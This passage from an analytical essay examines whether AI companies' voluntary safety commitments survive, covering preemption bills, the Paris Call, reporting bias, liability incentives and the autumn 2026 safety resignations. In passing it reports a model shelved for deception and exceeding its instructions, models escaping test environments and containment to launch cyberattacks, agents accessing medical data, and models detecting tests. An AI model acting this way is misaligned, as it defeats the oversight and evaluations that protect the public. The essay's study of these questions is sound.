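The companies have also drafted proposals. In June OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws, with CAISI as the main federal body for AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the plan as "reverse federalism", since it would copy rules from California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Anthropic circulated a bill privately until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators of models wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates considered it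 weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In mid-September, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, Congress had passed none of the proposals described here, and SB 53 remained in force.

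If Congress overrides the state laws, researchers will be able to study a case they have lacked so far, in which a law required companies to publish frameworks until a known date and then stopped. They would need to save each company's current legal and voluntary documents beforehand. They would also have to account for European law, which would still apply. A company that needs a framework for the AI Office anyway would gain little by withdrawing it in California, so the documents might survive even if no American official could enforce them. Conduct that European regulators can't easily see, such as how a company uses its models internally in San Francisco, would be better evidence of what companies do when the legal pressure is gone.

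### The Paris Call

While Congress argued, other governments went back to collecting promises. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine countries, but dropped the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies.

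The United States and China didn't sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the meeting. Google and Meta had both signed the White House pledges in 2023, so their absence from the Paris signatories may have more to do with this document, or its hosts, than with promises to governments in general.

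The most concrete promise is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That is a sensible request after the Hugging Face attack. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If that wording is read literally, a company that allows no outside testing now could keep the promise by continuing to allow none.

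The declaration also contains no common limit on acceptable risk, no deadline and no penalty. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. Anyone scoring the signatories' compliance in 2028 would first have to decide what the declaration required, as with the White House pledges.

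## Whether the record carries over to safety commitments

Companies that sign safety pledges and publish safety frameworks are promising things that may later become very expensive. The history of other voluntary practices suggests a pessimistic argument about what will happen then:

1. Costly restraints tend to lapse when their outside incentive goes.
2. AI safety commitments rest on the same incentives.
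3. Those incentives will be weakest when the commitments cost most.
4. So the commitments will lapse when they matter most.

The argument also assumes that a commitment matters most when keeping it costs the company the most. That is often true, because a more capable model is both more dangerous and more profitable. But a company can sometimes block the danger without losing much profit, as Anthropic did with the classifiers on Fable 5. The argument is more worrying for commitments that a company can't narrow in this way, such as a promise to pause training.

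### How selective reporting can create a rule

Journalists report broken promises much more often than kept ones, so published cases can overstate how often companies break their promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies each make a promise, and that 20 break it and 80 keep it after the outside incentive disappears. If journalists report 12 of the broken promises and 4 of the kept ones, a researcher who collects the 16 published cases will calculate a lapse rate of 75%, although the true rate is 20%.

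In general, if a share b of promises lapse, and journalists report lapsed promises with probability r and kept ones with probability k, the share of lapses among published cases is

br / (br + (1 − b)k) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

Collecting more press reports doesn't help. With 1,000 companies, the researcher would find 160 cases, and 75% of them would still be lapses. The researcher would do better to list the promises before the incentive disappears and then follow every one.

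The pessimist can reply that some lapses never become public. Outsiders learned only from an executive's court testimony that Google's search division could train on opted-out pages. If 30 of the 80 companies that seemed to keep their promise had secretly broken it, the true lapse rate would be 50% rather than 20%. Press reports probably exaggerate how often companies break promises that anyone can check, and understate how often they break promises that outsiders can't check. Much of what safety frameworks promise, including internal testing and security, is of the second kind.

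Several restraints in the record were also replaced. Classifiers replaced the limit on who could use Anthropic's most capable models, and a federal law took over part of the data brokers' code. A pessimist could fairly reply that companies usually choose a replacement that costs them less. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, cost much less than the pause they replaced. It is therefore more accurate to say that costly restraints tend to shrink. Even that claim rests on a handful of cases in which the pressure clearly disappeared and outsiders could observe what companies did, and the evidence conflicts on what companies did afterwards in one of the best cases, the drug-price pledges.

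### What a company stands to lose in a catastrophe

A crawler that ignores robots.txt mostly harms other people, but an AI disaster could also ruin the company that caused it. This gives the company a reason for caution that no election or court ruling can remove. Even incidents well short of catastrophe are expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review records of what its agents had done, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). That would be about $180 million a year, though this is less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

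A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose releasing a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion for the world but only $0.5 billion for the developer. If waiting would cost the developer $2 billion in sales, it does better by releasing, even though waiting would save the world ten times that amount in expected damage.

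Executives and staff could also lose their own lives, and at least some of them take that possibility seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledges existential risks too, although lawyers would probably advise including such a warning whatever the company believed.

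People who believe AI is risky can still keep building it, because their decision depends on how much their own restraint would lower the risk. If stopping would only reduce a 10% risk to 9.9%, Anthropic's staff might see little point in it. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, rejects this reasoning. In an online Q&A covered by 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), he argued that Anthropic had largely started the latest race towards self-improving AI because its leaders thought one was inevitable. He said OpenAI had to drop projects such as Sora to keep up. If he is right, a company that slows down also takes pressure off its rivals, and the benefit of stopping is larger than 0.1 percentage points. But he can't know how fast OpenAI would have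 moved otherwise, and other developers might not slow down at all.

### Insurers and large customers

An insurer can turn a remote risk into a yearly premium. Suppose it charges a developer $500 million a year for liability cover, or $300 million if outside testers approve each model. The developer then has a reason to accept testing that costs up to $200 million a year, even if no regulator asks for it.

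The argument is still mostly theoretical, and it works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $5 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $5 billion accident as in a $20 trillion catastrophe, so the premium reflects only a tiny part of the damage a catastrophe could cause. A developer can also go without insurance if it dislikes the conditions. American nuclear plants carry liability insurance because federal law requires it, and insurers would have much more influence over AI developers under a similar rule.

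Large customers can demand safeguards too, but they mostly want to protect themselves, which is sometimes enough. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was unusually deceptive and tended to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts would object to the same faults. The bank would have less reason to demand a filter against biological weapons, because it would gain little from the filter and have to put up with blocked harmless requests.

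Some customers also punish caution. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that users responded to OpenAI's decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Posting such a promise is easier than moving a business to another supplier, so the actual loss may have been small.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares there would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which could lose value if people heeded his warning, so it is hard to dismiss the warning as marketing.

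But Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the race would force companies to cut corners later. His resignation is therefore evidence of what one insider expected, and doesn't show that Anthropic had already broken a commitment.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's existing habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, but had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping reactors or aircraft safe.

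Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered a request for comment on Coxon's resignation. Hubinger, however, wrote publicly that Coxon was right, and two other Anthropic employees agreed. OpenAI answered Robinson through a spokesperson, who said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had recently done so, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay appeared. But the reply still leaves OpenAI to decide when it needs to slow down, whereas Robinson thought that stronger incentives had to come from outside.

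Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind these models, went further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He conceded that company staff have much more information and far greater resources than the public, but judged that their safety work was not slowing the race enough. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and he asked readers for their help, so he was recruiting as well as giving advice.

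### Whether leaving helps

Coxon's resignation attracted attention, and his posts drew more than 115 million views. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to act. The resignation's effect on the companies is less clear. Both had already paused some evaluations that summer, after their models broke out of test environments.

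The expertise a company loses depends on who leaves. Coxon helped make models more capable through his work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Robinson had been responsible for telling the public about the models' risks. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an outside organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he wanted to prove independent checks are possible. METR gains his expertise but can apply it only to evidence that companies agree to share.

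A worried employee can influence a decision by threatening to resign, but can carry out the threat only once. If the most worried people keep leaving, the remaining staff are less likely to object to later decisions. Bengio would answer that employees aren't objecting much now. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Robinson also wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes.

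These accounts come from people who resigned. An employee who succeeds in stopping a dangerous launch has less reason to resign and may not be free to describe what happened, so the public hears more from those who failed. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that insiders can still have a lot of influence, because someone at OpenAI had to test the model, recognise the deception and persuade executives to cancel a planned launch.

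A few public resignations, especially by people who build the models, therefore probably add more outside pressure than they remove from inside. A mass departure of safety staff would probably remove more pressure than it added, because no outside body yet has enough access or authority to replace them. Hubinger's reply to Coxon showed that someone can warn the public without leaving, though that may be riskier at other companies. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make others reluctant to speak.

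### Public pressure after an incident

More capable models can cause more alarming incidents, which may bring pressure back just as restraint becomes expensive. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that earlier warnings about AI had little effect, but that events such as the attack on Hugging Face had made people readier to react by the time Coxon resigned. On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Five days later, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI gave up the GPT-6.1 Astra launch. At least in that case, restraint grew along with capability and commercial stakes.

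But public attention fades, while the cost of restraint may keep growing. Suppose that responding to public pressure after an incident is worth 40 to a company and that this value halves every six months, while restraint costs 10 at first and doubles in cost every year. After six months, responding is worth 20 and restraint costs about 14, so the company still holds back. After a year, responding is worth 10 and restraint costs 20, so the company no longer holds back. Another incident could restore the pressure, but relying on repeated incidents to maintain a safety commitment is dangerous, since one of them could be the catastrophe the commitment was meant to prevent.

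The public also has to find out about an incident before it can react. Jackson criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Coxon told Mills that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, so internal tests may not give a clear warning either.

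Staff pressure may weaken as models take over more of a company's research, because the company loses less when a researcher resigns. Staff could still speak publicly, but a threat to stop working would carry less weight, so they could lose much of their influence just as the most dangerous decisions arise. The older cases have no close parallel to this.

The claim that incentives will be weakest when commitments are most burdensome is therefore too strong for products the public uses, because incidents can create sudden pressure. It is more convincing for what companies do with unreleased models, especially once those models do most of the research.

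### Features that could help a commitment last

Whether a safeguard lasts depends on how burdensome it is to continue when a company is tempted to stop. Making it easier to run is therefore a good way to make it last. The safeguard must still block the danger, though, since a commitment that survives only because it never affects a decision is of little use.

Companies are more likely to keep commitments that outsiders can observe, because customers, rivals and regulators can respond only to what they can detect. Short and Toffel's finding that factories followed through better under close surveillance supports this. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept a promise not to release a model, but checking a promise about how it uses that model internally requires outside inspectors or reliable disclosure.

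Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has kept its word if it names the condition for ending a restraint. Microsoft tied its refusal to sell facial recognition to the police to a law that Congress has never passed, and it still refuses. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra missed its "bar" without specifying what a later version must achieve. But the wrong condition can make a restraint easier to drop. A company with a competitor clause may relax when its rivals do, while a test of the danger itself requires the company to keep the restraint until the danger falls. The company can still rewrite either condition, as Anthropic did with its pause promise, so naming one probably does more to expose a retreat than to prevent it.

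Of the factors linked to a voluntary practice's survival, outside enforcement has the best support. An enforcer can make breaking a promise expensive even after managers lose interest in keeping it. Legal backing probably explains much of Global Privacy Control's advantage over Do Not Track. The enforcer could also be an insurer, or a customer whose contract lets it cancel.

Rivals could enforce a shared limit on one another, but Benton points out that AI companies would currently risk antitrust liability by agreeing to one. Drugmakers faced the same obstacle with their price pledges in 1993. An AI company that wants its rivals bound by the same limits may therefore need the government's permission before making the agreement.
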